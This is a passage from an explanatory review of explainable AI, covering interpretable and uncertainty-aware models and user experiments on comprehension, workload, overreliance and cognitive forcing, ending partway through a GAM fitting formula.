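# Transparent models and the people who use them: comprehension, workload and expertise in explainable AI

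## What a transparent model shows and what its user must do with it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to make the output of AI systems understandable to people. Much of it concerns predictive models, which learn from past cases, such as loans that customers did or did not repay, and produce a number or a category for each new case. Designers can increase transparency by choosing a model whose workings a person can read, or by having the model output a measure of uncertainty with each prediction. Either way, the user has to read the extra information, make sense of it and act on it, usually with other work to do.

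Suppose a bank is deciding whether to lend to an applicant who earns $48,000 a year, spends 35% of it on existing debts and paid two bills late last year. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A model estimates each applicant's risk of default, and the bank declines anyone whose estimate is above 30%. A loan officer might see the estimate in any of four forms.

The simplest output is a single score, such as 34%. The officer compares it with the cut-off and declines the application. She has nothing else to do, but she has no explanation to give the applicant if he asks why.

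A linear formula with three terms gives the same result:

risk (%) = 20 + 0.4 × (debt payments as % of income) + 6 × (late payments) − 0.25 × (income in $1,000s)

Debt adds 14 points, the late payments add 12, and income takes off 12. Now the officer has to do some arithmetic and remember that the units differ, so a weight of 6 on late payments and 0.4 on debt doesn't make late payments the bigger factor. In return, she can work out that one fewer late payment would have lowered the score to 28, and notice what the formula leaves out. She knows, for example, that the score of 34 doesn't account for a better-paid job the applicant might start next month.

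The third form is a page of curves from a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per input. The curve for debt might stay flat up to 30% of income and then climb steeply, while the curve for income might fall fast at first and then level off. The officer finds the applicant's place on each chart, reads off the height and adds up the heights. For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, the officer usually still has to convert the sum into a probability with the S-shaped logistic function, which few people can do in their heads.

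Last, she might see 34% with a range from 22% to 46%. This display gives no reasons, but it shows that the cut-off lies inside the range. She must then choose between asking for more documents, passing the file to a colleague and declining anyway.

### Readable models, and explanations that come afterwards

The formula and the curves both come from interpretable models, meaning models whose own calculations a person can inspect. Decision trees, which are branching sequences of questions, and rule sets, which are collections of if-then statements, are also interpretable models. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) treats linear models as a special case of GAMs, so the loan formula above is a GAM in which every curve is a straight line. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) classes decision trees as simulatable, because a person can run a case through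 a small one from top to bottom, and linear models and GAMs as decomposable, because each part makes sense separately.

The user of a black box sees only the inputs and the output, because the calculation is too complicated to follow or because a company keeps it secret. Designers can add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces after training. A common kind is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to one prediction. SHAP is a popular method for this. For the loan, it might show debt at +9 and late payments at +7. The terms of the linear formula look similar, but they are the calculation that produces the prediction, whereas the attribution is a second calculation about the black box's own.

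In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019), Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known objection to post-hoc explanations. She argues that they can't be completely faithful, because a completely faithful explanation would equal the model and nobody would need the black box. An approximation can also match the predictions for the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explanation could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race, even though the model never used race.

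John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, argues for restraint in calling GAMs interpretable. They are non-identifiable in several ways, so different sets of curves can give the same predictions. If income and savings rise and fall together, for example, one fitted model may assign the effect to income and another to savings. A reader who sees only one model's curves cannot tell that a different set would give the same predictions.

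### Models that output their uncertainty

An uncertainty-aware model gives a probability, score or interval with each prediction. For a quantity such as a house price, it usually gives a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability, such as 95%.

Many neural networks produce a single number, so engineers need another way to get a spread of answers. One way is to train an ensemble of several networks on the same problem, each from a different random starting point or on a different sample of the data, and look at how far their answers differ. The networks tend to agree on familiar cases and scatter on unusual ones. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread from one network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, and engineers normally stop using it when training ends. In Monte Carlo dropout, they keep using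 it, run the same case through the network perhaps a hundred times with different units switched off, and treat the answers like those of an ensemble. The average serves as the prediction, and the range that holds the middle 95% of the answers can serve as the interval.

That spread covers only model uncertainty, which comes from having too few similar cases to learn from and which more data can reduce. There is also uncertainty in the data: two houses with identical entries in the database sell for different prices, and further sales records won't change that. To cover both, designers can have each network estimate the noise as well, and then add two parts:

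total variance = average noise variance + variance of the networks' predictions

Suppose five networks predict the price of a house as 290, 295, 300, 305 and 310 thousand dollars, and each estimates the standard deviation of the noise at 20 thousand. In units of thousands of dollars, the predictions have a variance of 50 and the noise a variance of 400, which add up to 450, or a standard deviation of about 21. If the errors follow a bell curve, the 95% interval runs from about 258 to 342 thousand dollars. An interval based only on the networks' disagreement would run from about 286 to 314 thousand, which is far too narrow. The wider interval still depends on its assumptions, so engineers should check on new cases how often the true price falls inside it.

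For the loan, the 34% already expresses the uncertainty in the data (of a hundred such applicants, about 34 would default), and the range from 22% to 46% expresses the model's uncertainty about that figure. An officer who takes a wide range as a sign of a risky applicant is confusing the model's uncertainty with the applicant's chance of default.

### What the user needs, and how researchers measure it

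The user first has to understand what is on the screen. Comprehension tests mostly measure a person's mental model, the internal picture they use to predict the system's behaviour. In forward simulation, a participant receives a case and predicts the model's output. In a counterfactual task, the participant says how the output changes when an input changes, or which input change would alter the output, as with the one late payment above. These tasks have right answers, but a good score doesn't prove that the participant followed the calculation. If a model declines most applicants, a participant can score well by always guessing "decline".

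Questionnaires instead measure whether people feel that they understand. In *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) developed, with 1,440 participants, a questionnaire about a model's inputs. They give the example of a bank that rejects a loan because the applicant's "income" and "character" were too low. Most people know what income is, but "character" could mean almost anything, and no amount of transparency about the model would clarify it. Because the scale measures perceived understanding, as its developers point out, a high score for an input suggests that people comprehend it but doesn't prove that they do.

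Workload is the second need. Cognitive load is the mental effort that a task demands. The standard self-report measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Some researchers use a single rating instead. Others time the task, ask participants to recall the explanation after it disappears, or record physiological signals such as pupil size. Time is hard to interpret, because a slow participant may be confused or just careful. Researchers can also assess the display instead of the person by counting cognitive chunks, the units that someone can hold in mind and handle as one item. Rudin cites the old rule of thumb that people can handle about seven chunks, give or take two, and researchers working with housing charts have expressed this kind of load as a formula.

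Expertise covers several things that don't always go together. Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject of the decision, such as lending or medicine. It is separate from knowledge of machine learning and from skill in reading charts; a loan officer with twenty years' experience may never have seen a GAM curve. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) reports that the worst misunderstandings occur when engineers hand their results to domain experts. The engineers deliver a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have explained the model, but the people who must decide want to know why one variable outranks another, or what would happen if they intervened. Some experiments also measure Need for Cognition, a questionnaire score for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, because people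 also differ in their willingness to work through an explanation.

Understanding a model, agreeing with it and deciding well are separate outcomes, and a person who agrees with a model less often can make better decisions. If a model gives the right advice on 80 of 100 loans, an officer who always follows it agrees 100 times and gets 80 right. A colleague who follows 75 of the 80 good recommendations and rejects 12 of the 20 bad ones agrees only 83 times but gets 87 right. Overreliance is following wrong advice, which the first officer does in 100% of the bad cases and the second in 40%. Underreliance is rejecting good advice, which the second officer does in about 6% of the good cases. Researchers often have people answer both before and after seeing the advice, to separate those who changed their minds from those who agreed all along.

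Understanding a model doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Somebody can reproduce the loan formula perfectly without knowing that it omits the new job. In one experiment with apartment prices, seeing the formula made people worse at catching the model's errors. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which explanations raised users' confidence but hardly affected the quality of their final decisions. It also cites a finding from an employment setting, where people preferred a system with explanations that made no sense to them over one with none.

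### Do readable models cost accuracy?

A common view is that interpretable models predict much worse than black boxes. If so, many users couldn't give up that much accuracy for a model they can read. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes accuracy and explainability as generally moving in opposite directions. According to *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025), lenders choose between logistic regression, which is easy to interpret, and large collections of decision trees, which predict better.

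In her 2019 paper, Rudin calls the necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs. When she worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and starting again. American courts use COMPAS, a proprietary tool with more than 130 factors, to predict re-arrest. Rudin reports that a three-rule model using only age and the number of past crimes is equally accurate. COMPAS's many factors also leave more room for typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the forms will contain an error.

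Her later argument is narrower and therefore stronger. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, starts from the statistician Leo Breiman's observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. If the set of good models is large, some of them are likely to be simple. But the set is large because the outcomes are noisy, meaning partly random even when all the inputs are known. Loan defaults are noisy in this sense, but the contents of photographs are not, since a picture of a chair always contains a chair. Rudin grants that very complex neural networks dominate in vision and language. She also counts GAMs and carefully optimized trees as simple. A plain linear model has to change the predicted risk by the same amount for every year of age, which she thinks is wrong for any model in criminal justice or healthcare that she knows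 of.

Both sides of this dispute assume that people understand interpretable models better. Bell and colleagues tested that assumption in two groups of 168 people, one from school education and one from real estate. The first group worked with models that predicted which students would fail, and the second with models that predicted which houses would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant saw one interpretable model, either a linear formula or a decision tree, and one black box, with or without a SHAP chart. They predicted each model's output for a given student or house and named the input that had the most influence on its predictions overall.

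The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two families on either task. Participants rated the interpretable models as more confusing. On the second task, the decision tree did worst because people tended to pick the input at the top of the diagram, whether or not it was the most important.

The experiment is good evidence that a tree diagram or a formula can hinder the reader, but weaker evidence that people understand black boxes. Each participant did each task only once per model. Everyone also received a general overview of how important the inputs were, which in principle contained the answer to the second task. Bell and colleagues also admit that the wording of the second task confused some people.

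The best black box was about one percentage point more accurate than the best interpretable model in both domains (89% against 88%). The gap was larger for the quarter of houses that each model ranked highest, where 85% of the best black box's picks were correct, compared with 78% for the best interpretable model. But participants worked with a different black box, a random forest, which also scored 78%.

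Newer comparisons mostly support a version of Rudin's position for data in tables. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024; journal volume 2026) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. Billa and colleagues ran 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Boosted GAMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were best at predicting quantities, but the ranking was not stable when predicting categories. Because the study compared interpretable methods only with one another, it doesn't show what a bank gives up by avoiding black boxes. It did find that models built to be sparse took much longer to train.

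Recent evidence also supports a trade-off between transparency and accuracy. In *TabArena*, a benchmark of 51 carefully chosen datasets, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) got the best predictions by combining many different models, which is far from transparent. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that GAMs lose accuracy where the outcome depends on many inputs acting together, though they remain competitive on tabular datasets, particularly small ones. The model in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) bases each prediction on past cases that a person can inspect, and a setting that leaves the user fewer cases to look through lowers accuracy.

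For noisy tables such as loan records, then, choosing a readable model probably sacrifices little accuracy, and a bank can measure the loss on its own data before choosing. Accuracy benchmarks don't measure whether a readable model helps the loan officer. That requires an experiment with users, and the questions to ask of it are what the researchers disclosed, to whom, and what the disclosure changed.

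## Apartment prices: when seeing the formula made errors harder to catch

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018; conference version 2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. Participants estimated each apartment's sale price with help from a model, and the researchers varied how much of the model participants could see. They recruited 3,800 people for four experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They preregistered the experiments, putting their hypotheses on record before collecting the data.

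Every participant saw the same eight features of each apartment: the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and total rooms, the floor area, the maintenance fee, the days on the market, and the distances to the subway and to a school. The model used either all eight features or only the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Some participants saw the model's calculation and others saw only its answer. Combining these two differences gave four groups, and the first two experiments also had a fifth group that worked without a model.

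The two-feature formula was:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The researchers gave the eight-feature model the same figures for bathrooms and floor area. They rounded the displayed predictions to the nearest $100,000 and chose apartments for which the two models' rounded predictions matched. With one exception, all four groups therefore saw the same prediction for every apartment, so any difference in their behaviour had to come from the display.

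In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned the true prices. Twelve test apartments followed. For each one, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers calculated two measures from these answers:

simulation error = |m − u_m|

deviation from the model = |m − u_a|

Here m is the model's prediction, u_m is the participant's guess at that prediction, and u_a is the participant's own estimate of the price. The bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. Someone who expects the model to predict $1.2 million, sees it predict $1.0 million and then estimates the price at $0.9 million has a simulation error of $200,000 and a deviation of $100,000. A small deviation is good if the model's prediction is roughly right and bad if the prediction is far off.

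### Ordinary apartments

For the ten of the twelve test apartments that had typical layouts, people who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's output much better than the other groups did (t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001). Here t is the size of the difference relative to the noise in the data, and p is the probability of a difference at least that large if the groups didn't really differ. People who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst of the four groups at predicting the model's output.

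The researchers had also expected people to follow the visible two-feature model more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, but they found no significant difference (t(994) = 0.67, p = 0.5). Participants would have done better by following the model more closely, because their own estimates were less accurate on average than the model's. People with a model still did much better than people without one.

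Participants from elsewhere in the United States may have had no feel for New York's unusual prices, so the second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and all prices divided by ten. The results were nearly the same. The short visible formula had a clear advantage in simulation (t(594) = −10.41, p < 0.001), and there was no significant difference in how closely people followed the two models (t(594) = 0.49, p = 0.626).

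The planned comparison sets a visible formula with two features against a hidden one with eight, so the effects of visibility and length can cancel out. That seems to have happened in the first experiment. When the researchers analysed all four groups together, people who saw a formula of either length strayed slightly further from the model on ordinary apartments than people who saw none (F(1, 994) = 5.83, p = 0.016, where F is another measure of difference relative to noise). Participants with the short formula said they were more confident in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't act on that confidence, and the difference in confidence disappeared in the second experiment.

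### One bedroom, three bathrooms

The last test apartment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The researchers invented it to exploit the formula's large figure for bathrooms:

$350,000 × 3 + $1,000 × 726 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

With one bathroom, the formula would price the same apartment at $816,000, so it adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. In most apartments, extra bathrooms come with extra bedrooms, so the bathroom figure presumably includes some of the bedrooms' value, but this apartment has no extra bedrooms. Two real apartments from the experiment each had one bedroom and 750 square feet. The one with a single bathroom sold for $849,000. The one with two bathrooms sold for $649,000, although the formula prices it at $1,190,000.

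All the groups with a model overpriced the three-bathroom apartment compared with people who had no model. Although the formula on their screens showed $350,000 per bathroom, people who saw it corrected the mistake less than those who had a model without the formula. They stayed closer to the model's $1.5 million in both the first experiment (F(1, 994) = 8.81, p = 0.003) and the second (t(594) = −4.16, p < 0.001).

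The effect was modest. The published variance tables imply a difference of about $37,000 in the first experiment, or a fifth of a standard deviation. In the second it was about a third of a standard deviation. An invented apartment has no true price, so the researchers had to count a larger deviation from the model's prediction as a better correction. This seems fair when the model values a one-bedroom at $1.5 million.

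The real two-bathroom apartment, also a test case, gives weaker evidence. It is the one apartment for which the two models gave different rounded prices ($1.2 million and $1.1 million). People who saw a formula and people who didn't did not differ significantly in how far they deviated from the model in either experiment. When the researchers later compared the estimates with the sale price, people who saw a formula did worse, and in the first experiment the difference was large (F(1, 994) = 31.98, p < 0.001). This is hard to reconcile with the deviation result, because for estimates between the sale price and the model's price, a larger error means a smaller deviation from the model. The evidence that visible formulas hide errors therefore comes mainly from the three-bathroom apartment.

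### Was it information overload?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think participants missed the apartment's odd layout because of information overload, with the numbers in the formula taking up attention they would otherwise have given to the apartment. They suggest that anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number already in view, may also have contributed. In the first two experiments, participants gave their own estimates while their guesses at the model's prediction were still on the screen. Those who could see the formula guessed high because they could work out what the model would predict. Those who couldn't see it seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed lower and had a lower number in front of them when they made their own estimates.

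In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before they heard anything about a model. They then went through the apartments again, saw their earlier estimate and the model's prediction, and gave a final price. With two estimates from each person, the researchers could calculate the weight of advice, a standard measure in research on how people use advice:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

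The first estimate is u₁ and the final one is u₂. If a participant starts at $900,000, sees the model's prediction of $1.5 million and ends at $1.1 million, the weight is 200,000 / 600,000, or one third. People usually move about that far towards another person's advice, according to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). A weight of 1 means the participant adopted the model's figure. Deviation uses only the final estimate, so it can't show whether participants changed their estimates.

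The planned comparison again found no significant difference between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one (t(819) = 1.27, p = 0.205). Across all four groups, however, seeing a formula did affect the weight of advice (F(1, 818) = 10.47, p = 0.001), and the signs of the reported tests imply that it moved people towards the model. In the first experiment it had moved them slightly away, so designers can't count on a consistent effect. Labelling the hidden model's predictions "Human Expert" for a further group made no detectable difference.

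On the three-bathroom apartment, the gap between visible and hidden formulas was gone (t(798) = −0.19, p = 0.847). Perhaps people who have to price an apartment unaided look at it closely enough to notice the bathrooms. But everyone in the third experiment gave a first estimate, so they can only be compared with people in the first two experiments, which also differed in other ways. In the third, participants practised on three apartments instead of ten, they no longer guessed the model's prediction, and the number on their screen was their own earlier price. Any of these changes might have closed the gap. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people within one experiment to estimate first or not.

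In a pilot version, participants estimated the price of one apartment, saw the model's prediction for it, and then moved on to the next. People with the two-feature formula soon began to give estimates that were closer to predictions they hadn't yet seen (t(239) = −3.42, p < 0.001), probably because they had learned the formula's figures for bathrooms and floor area. A loan officer who worked with a readable model every day might do the same, which would make her first judgement less independent than it looked.

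The fourth experiment did randomly assign its remedy, a message in red that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked participants to take it into account. Half of the 800 participants saw the message. All 800 had the two-feature model, with the formula visible or hidden, and didn't have to guess the model's prediction, which removed that anchor. The experiment used two odd apartments, the earlier one and a new one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, for which the formula gives a price of $1,140,000.

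As before, among people who didn't see the message, those who saw the formula corrected the model less on both apartments than those who didn't. Guessing the model's prediction beforehand can't explain this, because they hadn't made any guesses. With the message, both groups corrected the model more, and the gap between them was no longer significant.

| Experiment | Participants | What was new | Effect of a visible formula on the apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet |
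|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Less correction (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Less correction (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimates before any mention of the model | No significant effect (p = 0.847) |
| 4, no message | 397 | No guess at the model's prediction | Less correction (t(393) = −3.65, p < 0.001) |
| 4, with message | 403 | Message about the unusual layout | No significant effect (t(401) = −0.004, p = 0.996) |

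A gap that is significant in one half of an experiment but not in the other doesn't prove that the halves differ. If both halves were about equally noisy, the message shrank the gap by roughly 2.6 standard errors on the apartment in the table, which is fairly convincing evidence of a difference. On the 350-square-foot apartment, it shrank the gap by only about 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

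A bigger problem with the overload account is that the researchers didn't measure load. They collected no effort ratings and didn't test what participants remembered of the apartments. They used a red message to tell participants what was odd and ask them to use that information. This would help an overloaded participant, but it would equally help one who had read the formula easily and found it persuasive, since "$350,000 per bathroom" sounds like a reason for a high price.

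If overload caused the errors, longer formulas should also make them worse. This happened on ordinary apartments, where participants who could see the eight-feature model made the worst guesses at its prediction and the worst price estimates, although the researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the data. On the three-bathroom apartment in the first experiment, the number of features made no significant difference (F(1, 994) = 1.13, p = 0.288). In the fourth experiment, a formula with only three numbers was enough to produce the gap. Inattention to the apartment is a plausible cause, but we can't tell from the experiments whether people were overwhelmed or just satisfied.

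It also matters that the participants were lay people paid flat fees of $1.00 to $2.50, with no reward for accuracy. An estate agent would probably notice three bathrooms in 350 square feet without a red message. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, online recruits erred on about 76% of the cases the AI had mislabelled, and working tutors on 66%. This suggests that online samples exaggerate the problem somewhat, though the tutors' error rate was still high.

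The researchers used the formula to find the model's weak point. They saw its large weight on bathrooms and designed an apartment to exploit it, which they point out would have been much harder with a black box. A visible formula can expose errors to someone who is looking for them, but the participants were busy pricing one apartment after another.

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, tested how far the findings carry over to a similar task. On each trial, their 796 Mechanical Turk participants saw bar charts of feature importance for two models that priced Airbnb listings, and picked the model they thought would be more accurate. The charts showed between 1 and 19 features, and the number of features had no detectable effect on whether participants picked the better model. This doesn't contradict the apartment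 experiments, since choosing between models differs from predicting a model's output, but it suggests that explanations that help people predict a model's output may not help them with other tasks.

Which type of explanation worked best depended on the data. When every feature was a number, participants who saw a simple linear model did best, choosing correctly 55% of the time. When the data had extra columns, some of them categories, accuracy with the linear model fell to 47%, the worst result, while accuracy with SHAP charts reached 70%. That 70% looks less impressive given that charts with random bar lengths scored 60% on the same data, perhaps because people just picked the model with the smaller displayed error.

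### Making people think first

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues end with three suggestions for designers, which they leave for others to test: warning users about unusual cases, asking users for their own prediction before showing the model's, and hiding the model's internals until someone asks to see them.

Medicine and aviation have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to prompt people to think before they accept an answer, as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes. Such steps, called cognitive forcing functions, interrupt a quick judgement at the moment of decision. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with people receiving AI advice.

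Participants looked at photographs of meals. They picked the ingredient that contributed the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then picked a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour from a second list. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its mistakes. It correctly identified the main source of carbohydrate in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it failed to recognize that ingredient and recommended replacing a harmless one.

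Two of the designs were ordinary explainable AI. One showed the advice with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each substitute, and the other added a confidence percentage when the AI's confidence was low. The three forcing designs used the same explanations as the first. In one, participants had to decide alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer. Another showed the advice only when participants clicked a button. The third made everyone wait 30 seconds for the advice, with a message on screen that the AI was processing the image. There was also a version without AI. The analysis covers 199 Mechanical Turk workers, each of whom used two randomly chosen designs.

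| | No AI | Explanations only | Explanations with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main carbohydrate source, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing cut overreliance on the first choice from 64% to 48% (p = 0.003), but people with no AI still did much better on the meals where the AI was wrong. For the complete decision, including the substitute, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not significant.

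Forcing did not raise accuracy overall. People did better when the AI was wrong, so they must have done worse when it was right. Judging from the averages, they found the carbohydrate source in about 67% of the meals where the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who had explanations only. Forcing led people to reject some good advice as well as wrong advice, which offset some of the benefit. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A hospital that wants to catch a rare and dangerous error might accept it, and a bank with thousands of routine loans might not.

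The average combines three very different designs. They worked as a group, and the experiment found no significant differences among their results. This gives some support to asking for the user's judgement first, as the third apartment experiment did, but it doesn't show that doing so works better than a 30-second delay.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best. The average ratings show a weaker pattern. Participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but they rated the task as no more difficult than people with plain explanations did (2.84 against 2.86), and the differences in trust and preference were not significant. The stronger claim comes from correlations, which show that the more people trusted and liked a design, the worse they did with it when the AI was wrong. Communications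 of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a commentator who expects professionals in medicine or law to tolerate such friction and consumers to abandon products that impose it.

The researchers also split participants at the median of a short Need for Cognition questionnaire. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, forcing reduced overreliance from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mainly helps those who already do better at such tasks, and they worry that it could widen the gap. Their own figures only weakly support this. When the AI was wrong, both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the carbohydrate source, from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9% to 26% in the second. The groups differed more clearly on the complete decision, where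 only the first improved significantly, from 2% correct to 11%. Oddly, the first group also came to trust and like the system less. The researchers suggest that people who get less enjoyment from thinking might need, and tolerate, stricter forcing, which would be a step towards choosing the form of help for each person.

### Later results on forcing

More recent work makes forcing look less dependable. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, especially among people low in Need for Cognition. This fits the pattern Buçinca and colleagues suspected. *Who Does What?* (2026), a review of the roles people give language models in decisions, notes that some studies have found forcing to make overreliance worse, and mentions "alert fatigue"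 among physicians. A red message about an odd apartment works if it appears on two apartments out of eight, but people would probably stop reading it if it appeared on every second one.

Evidence is mixed on whether designers could get the same effect by giving people a reason to be careful. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), people could consult an AI assistant on reasoning problems. Compared with people who had no assistant, their accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. Payment for correct answers, together with feedback, did not remove this pattern. But in the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, participants who earned money for accuracy asked for AI advice less often and answered more accurately. Answering questions with an AI available is a different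 task from pricing apartments with a formula, but these results suggest that the flat fees in the apartment experiments may explain only part of the missed errors.

Another approach is to hold back part of the explanation so the user has to supply the rest. de Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone got a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. People high in Need for Cognition again gained the most.

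In the apartment experiments, by contrast, people who saw the whole formula did worse, but the tasks differ in what an explanation lets the user check. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A full explanation of a route can make checking easy, because the user can follow the path and add up the distances. With the apartment formula, participants could check the model's arithmetic, which was correct. To find the error, they still had to judge what a third bathroom is worth in a one-bedroom apartment, and the formula didn't help with that.

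## Housing charts: simplifying a model to a chosen level of effort

In the apartment experiments, the people who could see the eight-feature formula were the worst at predicting the model's output. This looks like overload, but the researchers didn't measure effort. An explanation can be complicated in several ways, so a designer who wants to prevent overload has to know which parts take readers the most effort.

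### Rules about aliens

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, used rule sets about fictional aliens to compare kinds of complexity, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. In the recipe version, participants saw some observations about an alien, a set of rules about its tastes and a suggested meal, and judged whether the meal fitted the rules. One line might define the alien as sad if it is raining at the weekend, and a later line might give a sad alien vegetables and candy, or spices. A clinical version used the same logic with symptoms and drugs.

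The researchers wrote the rules by hand to vary one kind of complexity at a time. To vary size, they used 2, 6 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each outcome. They also introduced between one and five new concepts. In some rule sets they gave each concept a name, like "sad" above, and in others they wrote out its conditions wherever they applied. Finally, they varied how often the same conditions appeared in the rules.

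In this first set of experiments, participants only checked recommendations. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) added two tasks. In the simulation task, participants chose a recommendation that would satisfy the alien. In the counterfactual task, they said whether a change to one observation would change the alien's satisfaction with the recommendation. Both teams recruited on Mechanical Turk and kept only people who passed a set of practice questions, which left 452 of 600 in 2018 and 367 of 900 in 2019.

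The table gives the estimated extra seconds people took to reach a correct answer. An asterisk marks effects that remain significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Change to the rules | 2018, recipes | 2018, clinical | 2019, recipes | 2019, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8* | 3.3* | 1.0 | 1.2* |
| One more term in each outcome | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4* |
| One more new concept | 8.4* | 4.6* | 5.9* | 6.0* |
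| Concepts named instead of written out | 15.3* | 11.8* | 7.9* | 13.0* |
| Conditions repeated once more | 2.4* | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

(For the 2019 experiments, Lage and colleagues write that lines and outcome terms slowed people significantly only in the recipe version, but their own p-values point to the clinical one.)

Each new concept added about five to eight seconds to readers' response times, and each repeated condition added one to two. Designers of rule-based models had tried to minimize overlap between rules, which amounts to avoiding repetition. Lage and colleagues suggest that they should worry more about length and new concepts. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because participants had to use every new concept to get the answer, while a repeated condition only made the right line harder to find.

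Named concepts slowed people down, although both teams had expected them to help by saving readers from going through the same conditions again. Part of the reason is that each definition adds a line. The rule sets had three concepts on average, and at the estimated added time per line, three extra lines would explain most of the delay in 2018 but only about a third of it in 2019. The rest may come from having to jump between the definition and the rule that uses it.

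Effects on accuracy were small. In the 2019 study, none of the changes to the rules had a significant effect. In the 2018 study, longer rule sets made people slightly less accurate in the clinical version, and more concepts made them slightly more accurate, perhaps because they had to concentrate. Participants were told to put accuracy first and speed second, so they probably handled difficulty by taking longer. The task mattered more than the rules. Counterfactual questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and people answered them less accurately in most of the 2019 experiments.

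People were mostly more satisfied with rule sets they could use quickly, and they rated long rule sets and those with many concepts as harder to use. But Lage and colleagues point out that Mechanical Turk workers earn more per hour when they finish quickly, so the ratings may partly reflect pay.

### Counting the turns in a curve

In the rule experiments, people wrote and shortened the explanations by hand. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) automated this for charts that explain house prices. Its method, Cognitive-GAM, is a compromise between a full GAM, which is usually more accurate, and a sparse linear model, which gives single weights to a few features and is quicker to read. It keeps some of the GAM's curves, replaces others with weights, and drops the remaining features.

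Fitting a GAM means finding the curves that minimize this sum:

Σⱼ (yⱼ − Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢⱼ))² + λ Σᵢ ∫ fᵢ″(t)² dt

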